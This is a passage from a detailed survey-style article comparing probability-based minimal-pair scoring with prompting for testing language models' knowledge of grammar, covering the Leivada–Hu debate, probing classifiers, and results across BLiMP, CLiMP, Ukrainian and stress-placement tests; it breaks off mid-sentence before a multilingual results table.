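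The most relevant evidence from newer models comes from *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026), which tested whether Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna could replace the people who check the labels of a test collection. One prompt showed the models a pair with its intended label and asked whether native speakers would agree. The models objected to more pairs under this prompt than when they chose the better sentence. On BLiMP, they caught 28% to 40% of the labels that most people had not supported, compared with 9% to 20% in the forced choice, but they also raised more false alarms. A strong tendency to say yes would have produced few objections, so this is some evidence against one, though agreeing with a label is not quite the same task as judging a sentence.

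Outside grammar, *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that current instruction-tuned and reasoning models still have extreme preferences for one answer, some for yes and others for no.

The choice of sentences can also make a model look biased. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, uses items that linguists wrote and then selected because they were difficult for current models. If many of these are ungrammatical sentences that models wrongly accept, the models will answer yes too often on this set, even if they have no such bias on ordinary sentences.

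Even an unbiased model loses information when it has to put its judgment into a few categories. Tang and Qu also had the three models rate each sentence from 1 to 5 without seeing its partner. In English and Quebec French, the models rated the intended sentence the same as or lower than its partner in 5% to 23% of the pairs on which at least three-quarters of people supported the label. Written yes/no answers have only two categories, so ties should be even more common, and a small but real difference between two sentences is lost whenever both fall on the same side of the cut-off.

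## Judging single sentences or comparing two

Comparisons of the two methods usually set probabilities on pairs of sentences against answers about single sentences, which changes two things at once. A researcher decides how to read the model, either from the probability it assigns to a sentence or from its answer to a question. The researcher also decides whether to score each sentence by itself or against a counterpart. Either way of reading the model can go with either way of scoring, so there are four kinds of test:

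| | Each sentence scored by itself | Two sentences scored against each other |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Call a sentence grammatical if its surprisal is below a fixed cut-off | Count a BLiMP pair as correct if the acceptable sentence has the higher LP |
| Answer | Ask whether a sentence is grammatically correct and grade each yes or no | Ask which of two sentences is better |

The table describes how the researcher scores the sentences, which can differ from how the model receives them. Only a forced-choice prompt gives the model both sentences at once.

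The two tests in the argument over the 80 sentences from 2023 are in opposite corners of this table. Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 answered 59% and 56% of the yes/no questions correctly. When Hu and colleagues compared probabilities within pairs, both models scored close to 100% on most constructions. Because the second test introduced both probabilities and pairs, these results can't show which of the two caused the improvement.

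Leivada and colleagues tested probabilities on single sentences. They took Hu and colleagues' probabilities, ignored the pairing, and looked for the surprisal cut-off that best separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. The best cut-off correctly classified 60% of the sentences with text-davinci-002 and 58% with text-davinci-003. Probabilities therefore did hardly better than the models' answers on single sentences, and nearly all of the improvement seems to come from the pairing. The sentences weren't quite the same, since fewer than half of those in the pairs came from the original 80, but that is unlikely to explain a jump of about 40 points.

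### The charge of double standards

Results like these are the basis of an argument by Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024), in *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans*. It has five steps:

1. Grammaticality is a property of a single sentence. A sentence either breaks at least one rule of grammar or breaks none, so it can't be slightly more grammatical than another.
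2. People can judge a sentence without seeing a counterpart.
3. If a model's probabilities reflected grammaticality, some surprisal cut-off would have most grammatical sentences below it and most ungrammatical ones above it. No cut-off does.
4. A model that needs a counterpart to tell the two kinds of sentence apart therefore differs from people.
5. Scoring models on pairs and people on single sentences hides this difference and flatters the models.

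Because they hold that grammaticality is all or nothing, they also reject a forced-choice prompt that Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank used in 2024: "Which of the following two sentences is more grammatically correct in English?" A model's choice of one sentence doesn't imply that the other is ungrammatical. They add that people can answer a question about degree because people also find some sentences more acceptable than others.

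Dentella and colleagues cite research in which people's judgments of single sentences were robust, even among speakers of dying language varieties who may have had little schooling. Leivada and colleagues looked for a probability cut-off between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, using 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on both the 2023 sentences and BLiMP. Each model's best cut-off classified 55% to 61% of the sentences correctly. The researchers chose each cut-off using the correct answers, so it would probably do a little worse on new sentences.

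The obvious defence of minimal pairs is that they hold word frequency and meaning constant. Leivada and colleagues answer that anyone who makes this defence concedes their point that surprisal measures how likely a string is, not specifically whether it is grammatical. In their 2025 follow-up study, Dentella and colleagues add that it is people who interpret lower probability as ungrammaticality. The model need not recognize the less probable sentence as faulty.

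### Fair tests and equal tests

Hu and colleagues reply that giving two groups the same test can be unfair, because the procedure may add a difficulty for only one group and so exaggerate the difference between them. This applies to people and models as well as to older and younger children. They borrow researcher Andrew Lampinen's example that nobody should judge a squirrel's intelligence by whether it can solve a Rubik's cube. Language models learn to assign high probability to the text they train on, so the natural test compares the probabilities of sentences that convey the same message.

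In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) use "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of overlooking a side demand of a test that causes a competent model to fail. They also warn against "mechanistic chauvinism", dismissing a model's way of solving a problem just because people solve it differently. On this view, a model could know the grammar and still sort sentences by a method that no person uses.

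The principle is sound but easy to abuse, because a model's defender can blame any failure on the test. Applying it requires evidence that a particular demand got in the way. White and Arase provide some for yes/no questions. The smallest Gemma 4 model they tested did far better on the same pairs when they compared probabilities. They scored pairs both times, so only the method of getting the model's judgment changed. Leivada and colleagues object that it is odd to call the task demanding when people find judging a sentence extremely easy. But the reply depends on the possibility that a task that is easy for people is hard for a model.

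People can judge single sentences, but their judgments are less clear-cut than the five-step argument implies. *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements* (2026) reports that ordinary people's judgments differed from the idealized ones that Dentella and others had assumed in an earlier paper. GPT-4o's judgments were close to those of ordinary people, but moved towards the idealized ones when the prompt asked for the view of a linguist with a doctorate in syntax. If people's judgments depend this much on training, a model whose judgments don't match the labels may still judge sentences much as ordinary people do.

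The inference that the model needs a second sentence for comparison is doubtful for another reason. In minimal-pair scoring, the researcher compares the two sentences' probabilities, so a high score doesn't show whether the model needs a comparison to judge a sentence when asked.

The complaint that sentence pairs flatter models is valid when a model's score on pairs is compared with people's scores on single sentences, because signal detection theory implies that the same judge scores higher on pairs. Hu and colleagues wrote in their 2024 letter that models show "human-like" generalization, but even a near-perfect score on pairs can't support that claim through such a comparison. The complaint doesn't apply to BLiMP, where the human benchmark also comes from pairs.

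The two sides are also partly answering different questions. Leivada and colleagues insist that the 2023 paper claimed only that the models did not judge well-formedness as people do. Hu and colleagues ask whether the models have learned the generalizations. A model could fail the first test and pass the second, as the davinci models may have done.

### Pairs in research on people

Linguists also often use pairs to test people. Haeussler and Juzek describe a large 2013 study by Jon Sprouse and colleagues, who drew 150 sentences that authors in *Linguistic Inquiry* had marked as bad or doubtful, and found or wrote a good counterpart for each. They collected judgments by forced choice, on a seven-point scale, and by magnitude estimation, in which participants rate each sentence in proportion to a reference sentence. Their main test was whether the marked sentence was judged worse than its counterpart.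 Even when participants rated single sentences, the researchers compared two ratings, much as minimal-pair scoring compares two probabilities.

Mahowald, Graff, Hartman and Gibson (2016) repeated this kind of study with 100 English contrasts, using forced choice and ratings. The differences ranged continuously from very large to small or nonexistent. We wouldn't expect this if sentences fell into two sharply separate classes, but it doesn't refute the claim that grammaticality is all or nothing, because participants can report only acceptability, which Leivada and colleagues accept comes in degrees.

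Most studies of this kind measured how often linguists report a contrast that isn't real. Almeida and Sprouse (2017), in *Design sensitivity and statistical power in acceptability judgment experiments*, examined the opposite error, missing a contrast that is real. They estimated the statistical power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of forced choice, rating scales, magnitude estimation and yes/no judgments for 50 real contrasts of different sizes. They used experiments and simulated samples of 5 to 100 participants, so that linguists could choose a task and a sample size to suit the contrast they wanted to detect.

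Hofmeister (2012) argues in teaching slides that forced choice gives the best chance of finding an effect, because its design pushes participants to find a difference. Ratings can still be more informative, because they also place each sentence on a scale. In a forced choice, participants must pick one sentence even if both are fine or both are terrible.

Comparing the probabilities of two closely matched sentences can reveal a small effect of grammar that would be obscured by the other differences between unrelated sentences, but it doesn't tell a researcher whether either sentence is acceptable. This hardly matters to a linguist testing a hypothesis about one contrast, but it matters a good deal to someone who wants a model to mark errors in a text, where there is no matching sentence to compare.

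### Why no probability cut-off works

Hu and colleagues agree with their critics that probability separates unpaired sentences badly. They argue that their framework of messages and errors predicts this, and they tested the prediction in English with GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B. They pooled grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from BLiMP, SCaMP, SyntaxGym, CoLA and the *Linguistic Inquiry* set, and ignored any pairing. They then scored each sentence in five ways:

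| Score | Formula | What it adjusts for |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | LP(s) | Nothing |
| Comparison with uniform random tokens | LP(s) + n · log V | Length |
| Comparison with tokens drawn by frequency | LP(s) − U(s) | Word frequency and length |
| SLOR | (LP(s) − U(s)) / n | Word frequency and length |
| MeanLP | LP(s) / n | Length |

V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and U(s) is the sum of the tokens' log frequencies, as before. The two comparisons with random tokens are Bayes factors, which measure how much better one explanation accounts for the data than another. Here, the explanations are that the language model produced the sentence and that the tokens were drawn at random. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so the uniform version adds about 10.8 per token to the score.

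To measure separation without choosing a cut-off, they used AUC, the chance that a random grammatical sentence outscores a random ungrammatical one. Neither model's AUC exceeded 0.75 with any of the five scores, of which MeanLP and SLOR did best. On the minimal pairs, the same models chose correctly about 80% of the time. The gap was larger when both measures used the same sentences. For the six models that Wang and colleagues tested on BLiMP, MeanLP was right on 75% to 80% of pairs, but its AUC over all the sentences was about 0.58 to 0.62.

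Varied messages explain most of this. Take a grammatical sentence g that expresses the message m₁, and an unrelated ungrammatical string u, which is one error away from expressing m₂. In the framework, g is more probable than u if

log P(m₁) − log P(m₂) > log ε − log K

With the earlier values, an error rate ε of 0.01 and K = 20 possible errors, the right-hand side is −7.6. The ungrammatical string is therefore more probable than the grammatical one whenever its message is more than 2,000 times as probable. This can't happen in a well-matched pair, because both strings have the same message, but it is very common among unrelated sentences. The invented messages about shoes and bagpipes, for example, differed in probability by a factor of a million.

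This lowers AUC more when messages vary more widely in log-probability. Suppose these log-probabilities follow the same bell curve for grammatical and ungrammatical strings. AUC would be above 0.99 with a standard deviation of 2, 0.86 with 5, and 0.70 with 10. The model's grammar is equally good in all three cases, and it would get every matched pair right.

If the ungrammatical strings express more probable messages than the grammatical ones, AUC can fall below 0.5. This may have happened in Wang and colleagues' results for Russian, where MeanLP had an AUC of 0.44 to 0.47 in the four models they tested.

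A second reason, which holds for any model that gives every string some probability, is that sentences can be any length. The probabilities of all possible strings can't add up to more than 1, so if a faulty string has a probability of 10⁻¹³, at most 10¹³ strings can be at least that probable. But a language with no longest sentence has infinitely many grammatical sentences, so all but a finite number of them must be less probable than the faulty string. For example, "\*The key to the cabinets are on the table" is more likely to appear in a text than almost any correct sentence of forty words.

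Dividing by length removes much of this second problem, which is probably why MeanLP and SLOR did best. Subtracting the word-frequency term U can also help, but only if it makes the scores vary less, which happens when the standard deviation of U is less than 2ρ times that of LP, where ρ is their correlation. Neither adjustment corrects much for a sentence that is short and uses common words but says something odd.

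Hu and colleagues find it counterintuitive that models almost always write grammatical text yet separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences so badly. Their own framework largely explains this. With an error rate of 0.01, ungrammatical strings together get about 1% of the probability, so a model that samples from its own probabilities rarely produces one. But a common ungrammatical string can still be more probable than most individual grammatical sentences, because the other 99% is spread across so many of them.

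The missing cut-off is therefore not evidence that a model lacks grammar, because even a perfect model of text by writers who know the grammar would have the same problem. But the result is also weak support for the framework, since Hu and colleagues predicted only that separation might be poor, and almost any figure clearly below 1 would have fitted. In their appendix, they more specifically expect better models to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better, partly because such models give less probability to errors. This prediction fares less well in Wang and colleagues' results for BLiMP, where Llama had an AUC of about 0.61 with 1 billion parameters and no higher with 8 billion.

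### Looking inside the model

Even if a model's probabilities mix grammar with other factors, the model might represent grammar separately before it computes them. At every token, each layer computes a list of numbers called its internal state (4,096 numbers per layer in the larger Llama). A classifier trained on these numbers scores one sentence at a time, so it directly tests the claim that models do not distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences when each is taken alone.

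Wang and colleagues started with 50,000 sentences from newspaper articles and old books. A program made the ungrammatical examples by inserting, deleting or shuffling up to five words in each. As a check, they had Claude Opus 4.6 judge a sample, and it accepted about 94% of the originals and 6% of the altered copies. For each sentence, the classifier computes

P(grammatical) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the internal state at the last token, the weights w and the constant b come from training, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues chose the layer using only these artificial examples, then tested the classifiers on sentences written to test grammar. These are the approximate ranges for six base models with 1 to 9 billion parameters:

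| Test | MeanLP | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, pairs (accuracy) | 75–80% | 80–88% |
| BLiMP, single sentences (AUC) | 0.58–0.62 | 0.71–0.79 |
| CoLA, single sentences (AUC) | 0.63–0.69 | 0.75–0.82 |
| SyntaxGym, single sentences (AUC) | 0.51–0.54 | 0.57–0.69 |

The classifiers outperform probability by more on single sentences, where probability is weakest, than on pairs. Their lead on pairs may be partly due to the scoring rule, because Ide and colleagues found that plain LP beats MeanLP on BLiMP. On single sentences, the classifiers were also more accurate than yes/no prompts with worked examples, for every model and collection. The two smallest models answered those prompts almost at random on BLiMP.

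The rank correlation between the classifiers' scores and sentence probability was 0.23 to 0.31 on BLiMP, 0.34 to 0.47 on CoLA, and 0.09 to 0.30 on SyntaxGym, lower than expected if the classifiers were only recovering probability. Adding a sentence's MeanLP as an input did not consistently improve the classifier, but this result is ambiguous. Another classifier could predict much of the variation in MeanLP from the same internal states, so the grammar classifier may already be using information about both grammaticality and probability.

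The English-trained classifiers also worked on other languages. With Gemma-2-9B, their AUC ranged from 0.65 in Russian to 0.83 in Swedish and was higher than MeanLP's in all six languages tested. On Dutch pairs, though, probability comparison did better than the classifier in all four models, so the classifiers' advantage again depended on whether sentences were judged singly or in pairs. Classifiers trained on one of the other six languages transferred poorly, with AUCs of 0.49 to 0.60 on the rest in the smallest Llama.

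### Tests of what the classifier detects

Inserted and shuffled words are crude errors, so a classifier trained on them might detect general disorder. Jane Li and Najoung Kim used real grammatical contrasts and an even simpler classifier in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*. They averaged the internal states of the grammatical sentences to get μ₁ and those of the ungrammatical sentences to get μ₀, and took the difference:

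θ = μ₁ − μ₀

They centred the states on their overall average, then called a sentence with the state x grammatical if θ · x was above zero, where θ is a single direction in the space of internal states. To guard against lucky results, they built the same classifier with shuffled labels and counted a success only if the real classifier was significantly better and led by at least five percentage points.

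In one experiment, Li and Kim fitted θ to examples from the linguistics literature and tested the resulting classifier on BLiMP's 67 sentence types. It succeeded on 13% of the types in the smallest of 25 models, the 14-million-parameter Pythia, and on 94% in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3. Its accuracy on single sentences was generally lower than that of probability on pairs. To make the comparison fair, Li and Kim also scored the classifier on pairs. Its accuracy was then up to 13 points lower than that of probability in small models and up to 7 points higher in large ones.

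In another experiment, they fitted the classifier to a single BLiMP type, such as a form of agreement, and tested it on 39 others to see whether it had learned one kind of error or something more general. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, it succeeded on 94% of the combinations of training and test type. Excluding combinations in which both types came from the same area of grammar lowered the success rate by only about two percentage points on average across the models. Accuracy was still higher within an area than across areas, so part of what the classifier picks up is specific to the construction.

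The signal also appeared only once the two sentences differed in grammaticality. Classifiers detected it at the word where the error becomes certain and at the final punctuation mark, but found nothing beyond noise at the word just before the error.

Li and Kim had already checked that probability and plausibility explained little of the result. They also tested whether general acceptability explained it, using sentences that differ in truth, plausibility or how easily people can picture them. Classifiers fitted to grammar succeeded on about 11% of these contrasts, compared with 56% of other grammatical contrasts. To remove this overlap, they subtracted the part of θ that pointed in the same direction as these other properties, and performance hardly changed. When they instead subtracted the average direction from other grammatical contrasts, the classifiers could no longer detect grammaticality.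 This is good evidence that θ mostly reflects grammar, although it covers only the other properties they tested.

In Llama models, classifiers fitted to English worked nearly as well in five other languages as classifiers fitted to those languages. The English classifiers transferred much less well in Qwen3-4B and an older OLMo model. Some models therefore learn a direction for grammaticality that is shared across languages, and training on many languages may encourage this.

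The studies count against the linguist Roni Katzir's claim that the distinction between likelihood and grammaticality is "entirely foreign" to language models. They also weaken the argument that models must lack this distinction because no probability cut-off separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. A fixed boundary inside the model sorts unpaired sentences better than probability does. Still, even with the best AUC for BLiMP, 0.79, a random ungrammatical sentence scores higher than a random grammatical one about a fifth of the time. Neither study tested people on the same single sentences, so it is unknown how the models' performance compares with that of humans.

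A trained classifier also doesn't show that a model can judge a sentence by itself. People supplied the labels used to find the direction, so Dentella and colleagues' remark about who does the matching applies here too. To find out whether the model uses that direction, researchers would have to shift its internal state along θ and see whether its probabilities or answers change. It is also unknown how a sentence ends up on one side of the boundary, and whether this involves working out the sentence's structure. Li and Kim point out that the training text may include language lessons and papers about grammaticality, so some of the distinction could come from text about errors.

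## Which method is more accurate

Studies that ran both methods on the same pairs with the same models have produced opposite results. In the earliest studies, comparing sentence probabilities was almost always more accurate than prompting the model. In more recent ones, prompting has been more accurate for many large models in English, while comparing probabilities has usually remained more accurate for small models and in most tests of other languages.

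### The early comparisons

Hu and Levy tested six models in 2023. Three were OpenAI's text-curie-001, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. The other three were Flan-T5 models with 80 million, 780 million and 3 billion parameters, which Google had tuned on a large collection of instructions. Flan-T5 learned to fill in missing stretches of text, so Hu and Levy used it to score sentences by hiding one word at a time, much as others had done with BERT.

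They took 390 pairs from BLiMP, 30 from each of 13 categories, and 345 from SyntaxGym, 15 from each of 23 suites. SyntaxGym normally compares a single region of each sentence, so they rewrote its items as pairs of whole sentences. They wrote three versions of a yes/no prompt and three of a forced-choice prompt, and ran each forced-choice prompt with the two sentences in both orders.

Comparing sentence probabilities was almost always the most accurate method, and the reported exceptions came from tests of word prediction and plausibility, not grammar. Every model that scored above chance with prompts was more accurate when it saw both sentences and had to choose one than when it answered yes/no questions.

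However, Hu and Levy's scoring put the yes/no prompts at a disadvantage. They compared probabilities within pairs but graded yes/no answers one sentence at a time, using the fixed-threshold rule. A model that leaned towards yes could therefore rank the two sentences correctly and still get only half the credit. The scoring rule can't explain the whole gap, because forced-choice prompts also compare two sentences and scored lower than probability comparisons. But the forced-choice scores were averaged over both sentence orders, which penalized any preference for answering "1" or "2".

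Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether the extra demands of a prompt disadvantage small models more than large ones. They tested 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, from the Pythia, OLMo, Gemma, Llama-2 and Mistral families. They used 650 BLiMP pairs and the pairs that Hu, Mahowald and colleagues had built from Dentella's sentences. Their only prompt was a forced choice, so they didn't directly test yes/no questions.

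Gaps at different levels of accuracy were compared using log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the accuracy. On this scale, a rise from 90% to 95% counts for more than one from 50% to 55%, because it halves the errors. Log-probability scoring was generally more accurate than yes/no prompting, but the gap was smaller for larger models.

The evidence for this pattern on grammar is fairly weak (p = 0.046), and it didn't hold in every family. All the Pythia and OLMo models stayed close to chance when prompted. Hu and Frank suggest that Pythia may have behaved differently because it had about a tenth as much training text as the others. That can't explain OLMo, which trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. Later evidence for an effect of size is stronger. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) found that probability scoring was more accurate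 for models below 70 billion parameters, and prompting was more accurate for models with 70 billion or more.

### Nine methods in English and Chinese

Ide and colleagues suspected that the early prompts were simply too basic. They compared nine methods on all of BLiMP and CLiMP, using four base models and their tuned versions, six models for each language. These are the accuracies for four of the methods. Except for LP, each figure is an average over five wordings:

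| Collection and model | LP | In-template LP | Forced choice (A/B) | Yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, Llama-3-70B | 79.6% | 84.4% | 77.4% | 73.6% |
| BLiMP, Llama-3-70B, tuned | 77.1% | 83.5% | 81.9% | 88.9% |
| BLiMP, Mixtral | 82.5% | 84.0% | 76.5% | 84.1% |
| BLiMP, Mixtral, tuned | 82.3% | 83.5% | 80.5% | 84.0% |
| BLiMP, Qwen2 | 80.4% | 83.9% | 80.8% | 89.0% |
| BLiMP, Qwen2, tuned | 79.7% | 80.1% | 82.5% | 86.8% |
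| CLiMP, Llama-3-70B | 83.2% | 85.7% | 68.0% | 76.3% |
| CLiMP, Llama-3-70B, tuned | 80.4% | 82.9% | 69.2% | 76.9% |
| CLiMP, Yi-1.5 | 86.8% | 87.4% | 74.2% | 78.2% |
| CLiMP, Yi-1.5, tuned | 85.3% | 86.8% | 75.5% | 81.7% |
| CLiMP, Qwen2 | 85.4% | 87.9% | 77.3% | 87.2% |
| CLiMP, Qwen2, tuned | 85.4% | 86.2% | 80.9% | 83.9% |

On the English pairs, yes/no prompting was the most accurate method for every model except the Llama-3 base model. On the Chinese pairs, in-template LP was the most accurate for all six models, and yes/no prompting was less accurate than plain LP for all but the Qwen2 base model. The Qwen2 base model also gave better yes/no answers than its instruction-tuned version in both languages, so a model doesn't always need instruction tuning to answer such questions well.

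In-template LP helped every model, although it asks no question. If T is the introductory line that calls the sentence s acceptable, the log-probability of the whole text is

LP(T, s) = LP(T) + log P(s | T)

Both sentences in a pair follow the same line, so LP(T) cancels out and only each sentence's probability given that line matters. In the framework of messages and errors, the line should lower ε, the chance of an error, because people presumably make fewer slips in a sentence they have announced as acceptable. Halving ε would raise the acceptable sentence's log probability relative to the other's by log 2, or about 0.7, which would correct any pair the model had got wrong by less than that. The content of the line probably matters, since Sinha and colleagues found that unrelated text before a pair made no difference.

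Forced choice did worse than yes/no prompting in 11 of the 12 rows. Ide and colleagues conclude that models have trouble with labels such as A and B, and they found that some models preferred one letter. But they showed each pair only once, in a random order, and graded the letter the model chose, so a preference for "A" lowered accuracy. The within-pair rule kept a preference for "Yes" from doing the same in yes/no prompting. Forced choice's lower accuracy may reflect this difference in scoring as well as any trouble with labels.

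Yes/no prompting and in-template LP were better on different parts of grammar. In English, yes/no prompting was better on agreement and on binding, the rules for what words such as "themselves" can refer to. In-template LP was better on quantifiers and on ellipsis, where a sentence leaves out words that the reader can fill in. In Chinese, yes/no prompting was better on coverbs, verb-like words that work much like prepositions, and in-template LP was better on the rule that modifiers come before the noun.

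Because the methods had different strengths, Ide and colleagues combined them. They had ten sets of predictions for each model, five from each method, and let samples of five sets vote on every pair. For the Qwen2 base model on BLiMP, three yes/no votes and two in-template votes reached 90.2%, while five yes/no votes reached 89.5%. On CLiMP, the best mixture reached 90.5%, against 88.4% for in-template votes alone. The gains were small, and the best mixture differed between BLiMP and CLiMP, so a researcher would have to choose a mixture without knowing which would do better.

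Ide and colleagues compare the 90.2% from a vote among five predictions with a human score of 88.6%. The annotators' majority vote, which scored 96.4%, is a closer comparison because it also combines several judgments.

Some pairs were hard whichever method the researchers used. In some BLiMP types, the ungrammatical sentence contains the same words as the grammatical one in a different order:

- What reports did Rose hate and James find?
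- \*What did Rose hate reports and James find?

Accuracy averaged 71.6% on these types and 87.9% on the rest. People also found them harder, but the gap was much smaller (83.1% against 89.7%). Ide and colleagues suspect that models are insensitive to word order. That may be part of the reason, but the example also tests an island (a structure that a question word can't move out of), and models did worse than people on island pairs with both methods. A fairer test would compare shuffled and unshuffled errors in the same construction.

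### Newer models and rarer words

White and Arase used LP, in-template LP and yes/no prompting on ten newer open models. For each of BLiMP's 67 types they generated 1,000 pairs with common words, 1,000 with rare ones and 1,000 with very rare ones. Averaged over the three sets, the large models scored as follows:

| Model | LP | In-template LP | Yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 77.4% | 80.0% | 81.1% |
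| Gemma-4-31B, tuned | 58.9% | 66.2% | 88.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75.3% | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, tuned | 76.4% | 81.1% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 76.6% | 79.5% | 85.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, tuned | 75.2% | 78.0% | 87.2% |

Yes/no prompting was the most accurate method for all six models. The tuned Gemma model ranked first under yes/no prompting but last under LP. White and Arase say that tuning consistently lowered accuracy under LP, but Llama's score rose by about a point. They suggest that the probability a tuned model assigns to a sentence on its own may reflect conversational patterns more than grammar.

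Results were less consistent for the smaller base models. Yes/no prompting was more accurate than LP for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 (81.7% against 77.9%) but less accurate for Mistral-7B (73.0% against 78.1%). Tuning lowered the small Qwen model's accuracy to 73.9% with LP and 78.7% with yes/no prompting.

The methods again had different strengths. These are the average scores of six base models on five types of pair with common words:

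| What the pairs test | LP | Yes/no |
|---|---|---|
| Which noun a reflexive such as "himself" can refer to | 65.3% | 90.5% |
| Which verbs can leave out their object | 66.6% | 87.0% |
| Agreement after a relative clause with a misleading noun | 65.5% | 82.3% |
| Question words standing in for a subject | 94.2% | 80.2% |
| The same over a longer distance | 95.7% | 75.5% |

These results match what Ide and colleagues found with older models on agreement and reflexives. They also show that LP can greatly underestimate a model's grammatical knowledge. A base model must have learned a lot about individual verbs to get 87% of the dropped-object pairs right.

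Very rare words lowered yes/no accuracy more than LP accuracy on some of these types. On dropped objects, yes/no accuracy fell by 14.4 points and LP accuracy by only 1.6, although LP accuracy started much lower and had less room to fall. Part of the decline comes from the sentences themselves, which are harder to judge with very rare words. White and Arase asked three native speakers to judge a sample. On types where the models had declined, the speakers' share of correct choices fell from 97.7% with common words to 87.7% with very rare ones, and they answered "cannot decide" twice as often.

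### Stress placement and invented markers

Pasternak compared the two methods on 282 pairs that none of the usual collections contain. The two versions in each pair differ only in which word carries the stress, and the context decides which one fits. Pasternak marked the stress in eight ways, including capitals, bold and italics, which made 2,256 pairs. The test covered 17 tuned models with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families.

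The probability method presented the context as the user's message and scored each sentence as a possible reply. Every model scored above chance. Without the context, the larger models still did slightly better than chance, so models can guess some pairs from general habits, such as stressing nouns more often than words like "the". The scores with context were well above the scores without it.

Probability scoring was more accurate than prompting in the smaller models. Forced-choice prompting became more accurate as model size increased, and it significantly beat probability scoring in 5 of the 34 combinations of model and wording, four of them with Gemma 4. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 reached 95.3% accuracy with one forced-choice wording and 91.7% with the other. Yes/no prompting was the least accurate method overall.

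Pasternak suggests that the probability method does badly when a sentence is unlike anything the model would write. A chatbot seldom puts a word in capitals or bold unless the conversation gives it a reason to. In forced choice, the marked sentences are part of the input and the model only has to answer with a letter, so it doesn't matter how unlikely the model would be to write those sentences itself.

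Both sentences contain the same unusual marking, so its low probability can't fully explain a reversed comparison. The marking must also affect the two sentences differently. For instance, a model might assign a much higher probability to bold type on a noun than on a verb, and this difference could outweigh what the context requires.

Pasternak tested this idea in a second experiment by replacing the usual markers with a random string of three to five symbols before the stressed word and the same string reversed after it. No model would normally write these strings, so probability should lose more accuracy than forced choice. Probability did lose more, and forced choice now beat it in 12 of the 34 combinations. The difference remained when Pasternak controlled for each method's accuracy in the first experiment, so probability's higher starting accuracy didn't fully explain its larger drop.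 Yes/no accuracy dropped to about chance, while probability stayed above chance for every model.

The second experiment is good evidence that unusual text lowers the accuracy of probability scoring more than that of forced choice. The size of Gemma 4's lead in the first experiment may have another cause. White and Arase found that the probabilities of the tuned 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 were poor even for BLiMP-style sentences with no markers. The two findings could also have the same cause, since chatbots rarely reply with isolated sentences like these either. Testing base models on the stress pairs would help separate the effect of the markers from that of tuning.

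### Ukrainian and MultiBLiMP

*Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych, 2026) compared log-probability scoring with forced choice on 1,444 Ukrainian pairs, using 19 open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Other developers had adapted three of the models to Ukrainian. Log-probability scoring was more accurate for 13 models, sometimes by less than a point. Forced choice was more accurate for the other 6, all of which had at least 3 billion parameters.

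They showed every pair in both orders and found that ten models chose the same sentence both times on fewer than 5% of pairs. They conclude that the prompted scores of such models measure a preference for one position, not grammar. Their own scoring rule doesn't support this. Let s be how strongly the model favours the correct sentence and b how strongly it favours the letter A, both measured in log-probability. The margin for the correct answer in the two orders is then

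m₁ = s + b and m₂ = s − b

The study counted a pair as correct if the average of the two margins was above zero. This average equals s, the preference for a sentence, because b, the preference for a letter, cancels out. The model chooses the same sentence in both orders only if s is larger than b in absolute value. Low consistency therefore shows that the model's preference for a letter is stronger than its preference for a sentence, but the preference for a sentence can still be real.

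The grading method changes the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 base model's prompting score by about 25 percentage points. The model chose the same sentence in both orders on 19.2% of pairs and was right on all of them. On the other 80.8%, it was right in one order and wrong in the other. Grading each answer separately, as Hu and Frank did, would give it 0.192 + 0.808 / 2, or about 60%. Averaging the margins gives 84.6%, which is higher than its LP score of 80.1%. A Ukrainian version of the same model never chose the same sentence in both orders, so separate grading would have given it exactly 50%, but it scored 75.8% with averaged margins.

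Babarytskyi and colleagues compared the two methods in detail only for the four models that were consistent on at least 60% of pairs. Three showed no significant difference, and the fourth did slightly better with LP. The cut-off excluded a tuned Ukrainian model that was consistent on 57% of pairs and scored 98.6% with forced choice and 88.6% with LP. If averaging removes the preference for a letter, there is little reason to exclude this model.

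LP failed most clearly on the vocative, the form of a name that standard Ukrainian uses to address someone. LP was right on 95.1% of agreement pairs but only 15.3% of vocative pairs, because most models gave the ordinary form of the name a higher probability. Forced choice was right on 32.5% of vocative pairs. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens raised LP's score to 32.3%, so length is only part of the problem.

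The labels in this collection follow reference works on standard Ukrainian. On the expressions copied from Russian that models most often got wrong, the models preferred the form that Ukrainians use. Log-probability scoring may therefore have measured usage correctly and still disagreed with the answer key. Prompting at least lets researchers ask for the standard form. *BLiMP-RO* (2026), a Romanian collection, separates 20 pairs in which both sentences are grammatical but one sounds more natural from the 488 in which one sentence is meant to be ungrammatical. On those 20 pairs, it would be reasonable for a model to answer yes to both sentences.

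Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, compared the methods in all 101 languages of MultiBLiMP. The prompt, in English, asked which of two sentences was correct and allowed only "1" or "2" as the answer. For the largest model they tested in each family, the average accuracy across languages was:

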